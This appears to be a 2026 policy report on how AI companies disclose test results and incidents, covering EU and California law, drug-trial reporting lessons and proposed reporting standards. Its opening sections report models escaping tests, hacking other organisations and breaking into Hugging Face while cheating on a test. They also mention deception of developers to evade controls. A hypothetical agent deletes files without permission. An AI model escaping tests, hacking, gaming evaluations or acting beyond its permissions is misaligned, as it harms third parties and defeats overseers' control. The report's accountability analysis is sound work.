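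The European Commission has not yet used its new power to fine AI companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or slip to January. They would concern the incidents in which the companies' models escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Commission said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

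Even if the Commission opens a case, it may lack the authority to punish the companies. The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Stanciuc's sources suggested that they could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. If the lawyers' objection succeeds, the Act would be weakest during testing, when outsiders have the least information about a model.

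### Telling a regulator but not the public

A company can comply fully with these laws and still tell the public very little. In California, companies send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests. According to an official analysis for the California Legislature, from 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on serious incidents, but with the information anonymised and combined. A reader might learn that there were four incidents in a year but not which company was responsible for any of them.

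The reports to officials can also contain little detail. According to Mayer Brown (2025), an incident notice under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The definition of a critical incident is narrow, mostly requiring death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

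OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal test. Nobody is known to have been hurt. A company could argue that an incident like this doesn't meet any part of California's definition, so it wouldn't have to report it, even to the state. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but Hugging Face, as the victim, might have revealed it anyway.

Confidential reporting lets officials see sensitive details and ask questions that a published document doesn't answer. But Charnock and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose or make public. Two companies could therefore send regulators very different reports and both comply. Officials can't compare the reports well unless they ask both companies for the same facts.

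### Omissions that remain lawful

Much of the selective disclosure described in this report is probably legal in the United States. A company can usually announce how many users it has and leave out its success rate. It can test 27 private variants and publish only the winner's score, as long as it doesn't imply that it tested only one. It can decline an outside review or skip a test it never promised to run. It can also leave its worst benchmark out of a chart, though claiming "best on every benchmark we ran" would then be a lie.

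SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the full version for five years. This is better than an undisclosed omission, because readers at least know that something is missing and the state could later demand to see it.

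SB 53 also makes it harder to weaken a safety framework quietly. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu found that companies' own summaries often failed to identify changes to their safety promises. The requirement should help, though a company could justify a change without mentioning that it had weakened a promise.

### Fuller disclosure or vaguer wording

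Anthropic's share filing is evidence that liability can lead a company to disclose facts it might not otherwise volunteer. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) describes the volume of warnings, and Nolan noted that they include existential risks to humanity. More important, Anthropic reported in the filing that it had met its threshold, apparently before it told anyone else.

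The same filing also supports the opposite view. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, amid a lot of repetitive boilerplate. A general warning can protect a company in court, because the company can say it told investors about the danger, but it is much less useful to an investor who wants to know how likely the danger is. Ninety pages of warnings also make it harder to notice that one sentence changed from "may" to "have".

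Courts give companies another reason to be vague. They usually dismiss investors' claims over general boasts, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on such statements. In a 2019 case against the insurer Cigna, a federal appeals court refused to treat general statements about integrity and compliance as fraud, even though regulators had found serious failings at the company. By that logic, "we take safety extremely seriously" carries less legal risk than "attackers defeated our safeguards in 3 percent of trials", because a shareholder could prove the specific figure wrong.

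A 1994 study of 93 American companies by the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner found that they gave early warning of about a quarter of their large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than a tenth of other results. Skinner argued that fear of lawsuits encouraged them to warn investors early. But they tended to disclose bad news less precisely, describing the current quarter in words, whereas they usually gave figures for the year's earnings when the news was good.

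Being sued seems to make companies say less. In a 2009 study of 827 disclosure lawsuits, Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found that the companies gave investors less information afterwards. A company in trouble may want to say less anyway, so the lawsuits may not explain the whole decline. The study also concerns earnings, which a company eventually has to report. An AI company might never have to publish a safety result, so a vague early warning could be all that readers ever get.

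SB 53's ban on misleading statements could have a similar effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest response is to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Nobody has yet shown that companies are doing this. The law limits how much they could leave unsaid, since large developers must publish their frameworks and test results. But it doesn't require executives to give interviews or researchers to write blog posts, which a cautious lawyer would cut first.

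## Reporting standards that would make claims comparable and auditable

Two companies can obey every disclosure law and still publish success rates that nobody can compare, because these laws rarely specify how to measure success. A reporting standard, meaning an agreed list of facts to publish with each claim, could make the rates comparable.

Two claims are comparable if they use the same measure under the same conditions. A claim is auditable if an outsider can trace it to the evidence behind it. Suppose two companies run the same 500-question test with the same settings and publish only the settings and their scores. The scores are comparable, but outsiders can't check them. If one company instead writes its own test and releases every question, answer and log, outsiders can check its score but have no other score to compare it with.

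Two scores reported under the same test name may not be comparable, because they can come from different versions of the test. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give the example of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one right answer. Its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent, so a reader would have seen no progress. After OpenAI published its report, the test's designers recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every right answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent.

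Reed and colleagues ran into the same problem when they added human experts' scores to Google's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro to show that the model beat the experts on some of the tests. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder version than the model, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge in a note under the chart.

Comparing models under the same conditions can require different prompts. *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It recommends always marking answers by the same rules, but notes that evaluators may need to prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do.

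### Lessons from drug trials

Medicine has decades of experience with selective reporting. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) which trials it will rely on and how it will measure success. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never reach a journal.

In 2008 Erick Turner, a psychiatrist and former FDA drug reviewer, and four colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The files covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients.

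| FDA's view of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| **Total** | **48** | **3** | **23** | **74** |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94 percent. In the FDA's files, 51 percent of trials were positive. The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but their average benefit appeared about a third larger in the journals than in the FDA's files (0.41 standard deviations instead of 0.31). Turner and his colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

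The 11 trials in the lower left of the table are the most relevant to AI companies because they were published. Their articles played down or left out the result that each trial was designed to measure and emphasized a more favorable one.

Researchers call this outcome switching. For six weeks in late 2015, the COMPare project, run by a team at Oxford led by Ben Goldacre, checked each new trial in five leading medical journals against the outcomes its researchers had listed before they started. On average, the 67 trials correctly reported 76 percent of their planned main outcomes and 55 percent of their secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without saying that they were new.

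The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days, and at least one journal published none. All five journals had endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard, which requires authors to declare such changes. Some editors replied that plans change for good reasons and that entries in trial registers are often incomplete. They had a point, since only 29 of the 67 trials had a full public protocol from before the trial began, but an author with a good reason for a change can still state it in a sentence.

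Later evidence suggests that registration helps. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, but in only 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over those years, including improvements in ordinary treatment, which made it harder for a new drug to show an advantage. In 2022, Turner and his colleagues repeated their study for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had honestly reported 7 of 15 unfavourable trials, compared with 3 of 36 in the first study.

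But a legal duty to report also needs enforcement. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues examined 4,209 trials whose sponsors had to post results on a US government website. Only 41 percent of the trials had results posted on time, and 36 percent still had none. The FDA could have fined the sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had never fined anyone.

A register lets outsiders see when someone has changed a trial's planned outcome measure or withheld its results. Whether companies then behave better depends on whether anyone checks the register and whether those who can punish violations do so.

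### The SEC's rules for a performance figure

American investors already have a standard for figures such as user counts. In January 2020 the SEC published guidance on the performance metrics companies include when they discuss their results in financial reports. Under the guidance, a company should define each metric, explain how it calculates it, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. A company that later changes its method should consider explaining the difference, the reason for it and the effect on earlier figures, and may have to recalculate those figures.

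OpenAI's Codex user count is a good test case because the company added ChatGPT Work users to it between June and September 2026. Following the guidance, OpenAI would have noted the change next to the figure of 35 million and given either the September count for Codex alone or the June count for both products, which would have taken two sentences. The guidance didn't apply because OpenAI published the counts in announcements, not financial reports.

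The SEC's approach does little to address which figures companies choose to report. A company can define its weekly users perfectly and still not disclose how often its product fails.

### Four proposals for AI

Researchers and governments have proposed several standards for AI test results, and they cover different parts of the problem.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, list 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Developers can use the list as a template, and outsiders can use it to grade a report, giving full, half or no credit for each criterion. Only information in the report itself counts, so a company gets no credit for a comparison with human performance that appears only in the test designers' paper. Like the disclosure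 indices, STREAM measures the reporting, not the quality of the test.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends that every evaluation report cover six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. It also recommends that evaluators explain their choices, assumptions and limitations. A reader of such a card would know, for example, whether a favourable review came from a firm that the company had chosen and paid, and that had spent two days with the public version of the model.

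Software assembles the Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues from results that are already public, so they need no new paperwork. Each score comes with warnings about missing settings, thin documentation, who reported it, and whether others got a different result. The software also traces a score to the exact subset of questions behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH was based on a smaller set called MATH-500. Each card has a short version for policymakers and a detailed one for researchers.

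*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced AI 800-2 in January 2026. This draft voluntary guidance covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results, and is mainly for the technical staff who run tests. According to ExecutiveGov, it recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and qualify their claims. In a companion report, NIST applied a more elaborate statistical method to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that in many cases the method measured uncertainty more precisely than current ones. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced further guidance on 23 July, which the international network based on the January draft. The network's ten members include the United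 States, Britain, the European Union and Kenya.

| Item | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | NIST draft and network guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | The threat it relates to | Its goal and scope | What the benchmark measures | Evaluators write it down before testing |
| Conditions and elicitation | Yes, with the model version and active safeguards | In outline; details left to other standards | Basic settings, with a warning if any are missing | Each change to the method, with its reason and effect |
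| Uncertainty | A measure of error and the number of runs | Left to other standards | Warns when scores differ, but ignores chance | Confidence intervals or standard errors |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Yes, and whether the company registered it | Only as an assumption about what counts as good | A link to any registration | The network leaves interpretation out |
| Reviewer, payment and access | Only where a reviewer vouches for withheld details | Yes, in detail | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Not a main subject |
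| Tests that the company ran but never mentioned | No | No | Only if the company registered them | Only earlier attempts at the same test |

The last row is the weak point. Turner found 23 unpublished trials because the FDA had a list of them, and none of these proposals would give outsiders an equivalent list. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

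The warning about differing scores in Evaluation Cards appears whenever two scores are more than 5 percentage points apart, whatever the size of the test, so chance alone can often trigger it on small tests. Suppose two organisations test the same model, which gets 80 percent of questions right on average, on separate samples of 100 questions. Their scores would differ by more than 5 points about four times in ten. With 1,000 questions each, that would happen about once in 200 times.

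### What adoption has shown

The best evidence on STREAM comes from company reports published before it existed. Reed and colleagues graded the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports would probably have scored lower.

For 16 of the 23 criteria compared, at least one company had given at least part of the information. No company came close to that on a single test. On its best-reported test, OpenAI met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria at least in part, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. Each company could therefore improve a good deal by reporting what its competitors already publish, and it would be hard to argue that those details are too secret or too expensive to provide.

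No company met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or the results that would have proved its conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues think concern about security or trade secrets may explain some of these gaps. They all helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies against their own standard, but they sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finishing. Companies have disclosed more since then, but OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra still left out the threshold for its research-bug test.

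Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving up to two points for each part of an audit card. The average score was 0.86. Reports did best on the limitations of the evaluation (1.30) and worst on who had chosen and paid the evaluators (0.15), which 17 of them omitted entirely. Thirteen gave no information on the evaluators' access. The reports came from outside evaluators as well as companies, so outsiders were leaving out these facts too. METR has since disclosed more, including a good deal about its access and its terms with Anthropic.

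Evaluation Cards have a different problem, because software can only collect what someone has published. Reuel and colleagues found that the typical benchmark had 10.7 percent of the information they were looking for. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. The field for a link to a registered plan was empty for every benchmark. The field is new and the software may have missed some plans, but it would have found some if registering them were common.

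Model cards spread widely after Hugging Face built them into its site, and nearly every popular model there now has one. But Chae and colleagues point out that the template's sections on bias, risks and limitations are optional, and that developers often leave them underdeveloped. Even a widely adopted standard lets a company look open while leaving awkward fields blank if those fields are optional.

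Large customers could insist on complete records, much as a medical journal can refuse a paper about an unregistered trial. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules. NIST has already agreed to support the evaluation of AI models that the US government's purchasing agency is considering. If a big buyer refused to consider models without a complete record, companies would have a stronger reason to produce one than any voluntary guideline gives them.

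### A minimum record

Combining the best parts of these standards gives a record with nine fields, short enough for a company to attach to any important claim.

| Field | What the company writes | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact version, tools, safeguards and settings, and whether customers get the same system | A score from a model that nobody can buy |
| Tests | A numbered list of every test it registered, including those it doesn't report | A bad result that never appeared |
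| Conditions | The number of attempts, the time and computing budget, and the elicitation | A generous budget, or a weak attempt to find dangerous abilities |
| Result | The score with an error bar, on one try and on repeated tries | Luck and inconsistency |
| Threshold | The result that would have changed the conclusion, and the date when the company chose it | A line that moved after the test |
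| Failures | Failures and incidents per task, and how much use the company checked | Rising failures behind rising use |
| Changes | Any new definition, method or product since the last report, with old figures recalculated | Growth that comes from counting differently |
| Withheld | What is missing, why, and who has seen it | A gap that readers wouldn't otherwise notice |
| Checker | Who checked which parts, who paid them and what access they had | Approval from someone who saw very little |

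The second field does the most to prevent selective reporting, because readers can't otherwise detect unreported tests and private variants. It needs a limit, since engineers run thousands of quick tests while they build a model, and listing them all would bury the important ones. A company could register only the tests that it might cite in public or use in deciding whether to release the model. But it could then try a test informally and register it only once it knew that the model would pass. The company should therefore state in each entry whether it has already run the same test, or a similar one, on this model.

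Counts of failures are easy to misread without the number of tasks the company checked. Suppose Aldra's maker found four serious incidents in spring and 12 in autumn. Readers could not tell whether incidents had become more frequent without knowing how many tasks the company checked in each season.

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Share checked at random | 1% | 2% |
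| Tasks checked | 10 million | 40 million |
| Incidents found | 4 | 12 |
| **Incidents per million tasks checked** | **0.4** | **0.3** |

The count tripled because Aldra did more work and the company looked harder for incidents, while the measured rate fell. A company that published only the count would be penalized for improving its monitoring. The fall in the rate may also be due to chance, because with so few incidents the error bar runs from about 0.1 to 1.0 per million in spring and from about 0.2 to 0.5 per million in autumn.

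Companies would also need to agree on what an incident is. More than 400 people discussed managing AI incidents at a NIST workshop in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists collecting evidence and sharing information about incidents as future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses in many of its documents on AI.) Until there is a shared definition, each company should publish its own and keep to it, so that readers can at least compare that company's reports from one quarter to the next.

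### One claim rewritten

Here is a short version of the kind of announcement that Aldra's maker might publish:

> Thirty million people use Aldra every week, and developers have written two billion lines of code with it.

With the full record behind it, the same announcement might read:

> In the first week of October, 30 million accounts sent Aldra 4.2 at least one request. This count now includes our office app. Without it, the figure is 12 million, up from 9 million in June. We registered six tests of Aldra 4.2 on 1 September, and the appendix gives the results of all six. For the main test, we took a random sample of 1,000 coding tasks from customers who had agreed to share them. We ran the version that customers use, with its default settings and safeguards, five times on each task, with a limit of 20 minutes. Aldra's code passed the customer's own checks on the first try in 74 percent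 of tasks (error bar 71 to 77) and on all five tries in 58 percent (55 to 61). Before the test, we said we would recommend using Aldra without human review only if it reached 90 percent on the first try. It did not reach 90 percent, so we do not recommend using it without review. Customers rewrote or deleted 19 percent of Aldra's code within 30 days of accepting it. We checked a random sample of 40 million of the quarter's tasks and found 12 in which Aldra deleted files without permission, or 0.3 per million. We have withheld our monitoring method because publishing it would help people evade it. An outside firm, which we chose and paid, has seen the method. The firm also reran 100 of the coding tasks and compared our list of tests with our internal logs. It did not check the user count.

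The new version omits the figure of two billion lines of code, which didn't measure quality. It keeps the user count but shows that most of the 30 million came from a change in definition. A manager can also work out that she needs someone to review Aldra's code, which she couldn't have learned from the original.

This announcement is still open to suspicion because the company chose its own auditor, and customers who agree to share their tasks may have easier ones than those who refuse. But a critic can now name these weaknesses, and a competitor can run the same kind of test on its own model.

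The new version is also about fourteen times as long as the original, and few people would read it in a launch post. The company could put two sentences in the post and link to the rest: "Thirty million accounts used Aldra last week, 12 million of them for coding. It finished 74 percent of coding tasks on the first try and 58 percent five times out of five." A shortened version should always keep at least one quality figure, or the announcement will again report only usage.

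### Dangerous details

Some test plans and results could help a criminal, so companies can't publish all of them. McCaslin and colleagues allow a company to leave out such details if it shows them to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body. They also give an invented example of a partly redacted test question. It hides the name of the germ and the steps of the method, but still shows that the question asks for a detailed laboratory protocol and is slightly harder than the typical question in the test.

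A company can also use a hash function to prove that it made a plan in advance without revealing the plan. A hash function is a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file.

1. Before the test, the company writes down the system, the test, the settings and the threshold. It adds a long random number to the file and publishes the hash.
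2. It runs the test.
3. It gives the file to a reviewer who is bound to secrecy, or to everyone once the details are harmless.
4. The reviewer calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, the company hasn't altered the plan.

Without the random number, an outsider who knew everything in the file except a whole-number threshold between 0 and 100 percent could work out the threshold by hashing all 101 possible versions and seeing which one matched.

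A company could still cheat by sealing 20 plans, each with a different threshold, and later opening the one that suited it. The register should therefore number every sealed plan in public, and the reviewer should see them all. A matching hash also can't show that the company wrote the plan before running the test or reported the result truthfully, so the reviewer needs the dated logs to check both. Outsiders would still learn how many tests the company had planned, which is usually the information they most lack.

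### The cost to small developers

A record that is almost no burden for Anthropic could be a serious one for a company with five employees. Writing it is the easy part. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template, and when they wrote sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences.

Running the tests can be expensive. If each attempt at a coding task costs $2, then 1,000 tasks with five tries each cost $10,000. A small company can save money honestly by running fewer tasks and publishing a wider error bar. With 250 tasks, the cost falls to $2,500, and the error bar on a score of 74 percent grows from about 3 points either way to about 5. The international network says evaluators should weigh thoroughness against cost, but considers it an open question whether cheaper versions of existing tests count as good practice.

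The many small companies that build products on someone else's model could refer to the model maker's record for anything they haven't changed, and test only what they have added. The law already places its fullest duties on the largest developers, and a voluntary standard could do the same. But company size is a poor guide to danger, so a small firm that offers a model for unsupervised use in hospitals should still have to report its failures.

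### Training to the test

When every company reports the same test, each has a reason to train for it. Scores then rise faster than real ability, which makes comparing them meaningless. The most direct defence is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the programme will grade performance in selected areas. PYMNTS reports in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* that it will begin with models that handle both images and text.

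Secret questions make a score harder to audit, because outsiders can't see whether the questions are fair or the marking is right. The organiser could publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next round. That costs more, and scores from different rounds are comparable only if the sets are equally hard. To check this, the organiser could give one unchanged model both sets. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single sample question as a cheaper compromise, since one question adds little to the risk that models will train on the test.

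The network warns that automatic marking favours abilities that a machine can easily score, a distortion that secrecy doesn't prevent. A company might then improve Aldra's performance on questions with one right answer and neglect its advice on difficult contracts, which is harder to mark. Figures from real use, such as how much code customers later rewrite, are harder to train for, but a company can still improve them artificially, for instance by discouraging customers from trying difficult tasks.

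### Fixing a standard too early

AI testing is changing quickly, so a rigid standard could force companies to keep reporting results from tests that are no longer useful. If a regulator had required scores on SWE-bench Verified in 2025, companies would have had to keep publishing them after OpenAI showed that the benchmark was flawed. McCaslin and colleagues call their standard "version 1" and expect to stop endorsing parts of it later.

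Some kinds of test barely have a standard yet. The network's guidance doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, or uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves people's performance at a task. Uplift studies are very important for judging biological risk, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a first draft on them only on 24 November, and the public can comment until February 2027.

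One response is to let each organisation adapt the standard to its own needs. NIST (2026) took this approach in August with TEVV-Athlon, a framework that users can extend and customise to assess many kinds of AI system. This flexibility suits organisations that use AI for quite different things, such as a hospital and a bank. But two companies selling similar coding agents could each customise the framework to get a better score, which would again make their claims hard to compare.

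The minimum record avoids most of this difficulty by fixing the questions a company has to answer and leaving the choice of test open. "Which version did you test?" and "What result would have changed your mind?" will still be good questions when today's benchmarks are obsolete. Medicine has worked this way since at least 1996, when editors and researchers first published CONSORT, a reporting standard for randomized trials. They have revised it several times, most recently in 2025, while trials have changed enormously. When a company replaces a test, it should report results from the old and new tests together at least once, so that readers can tell whether the model improved or the test got easier.
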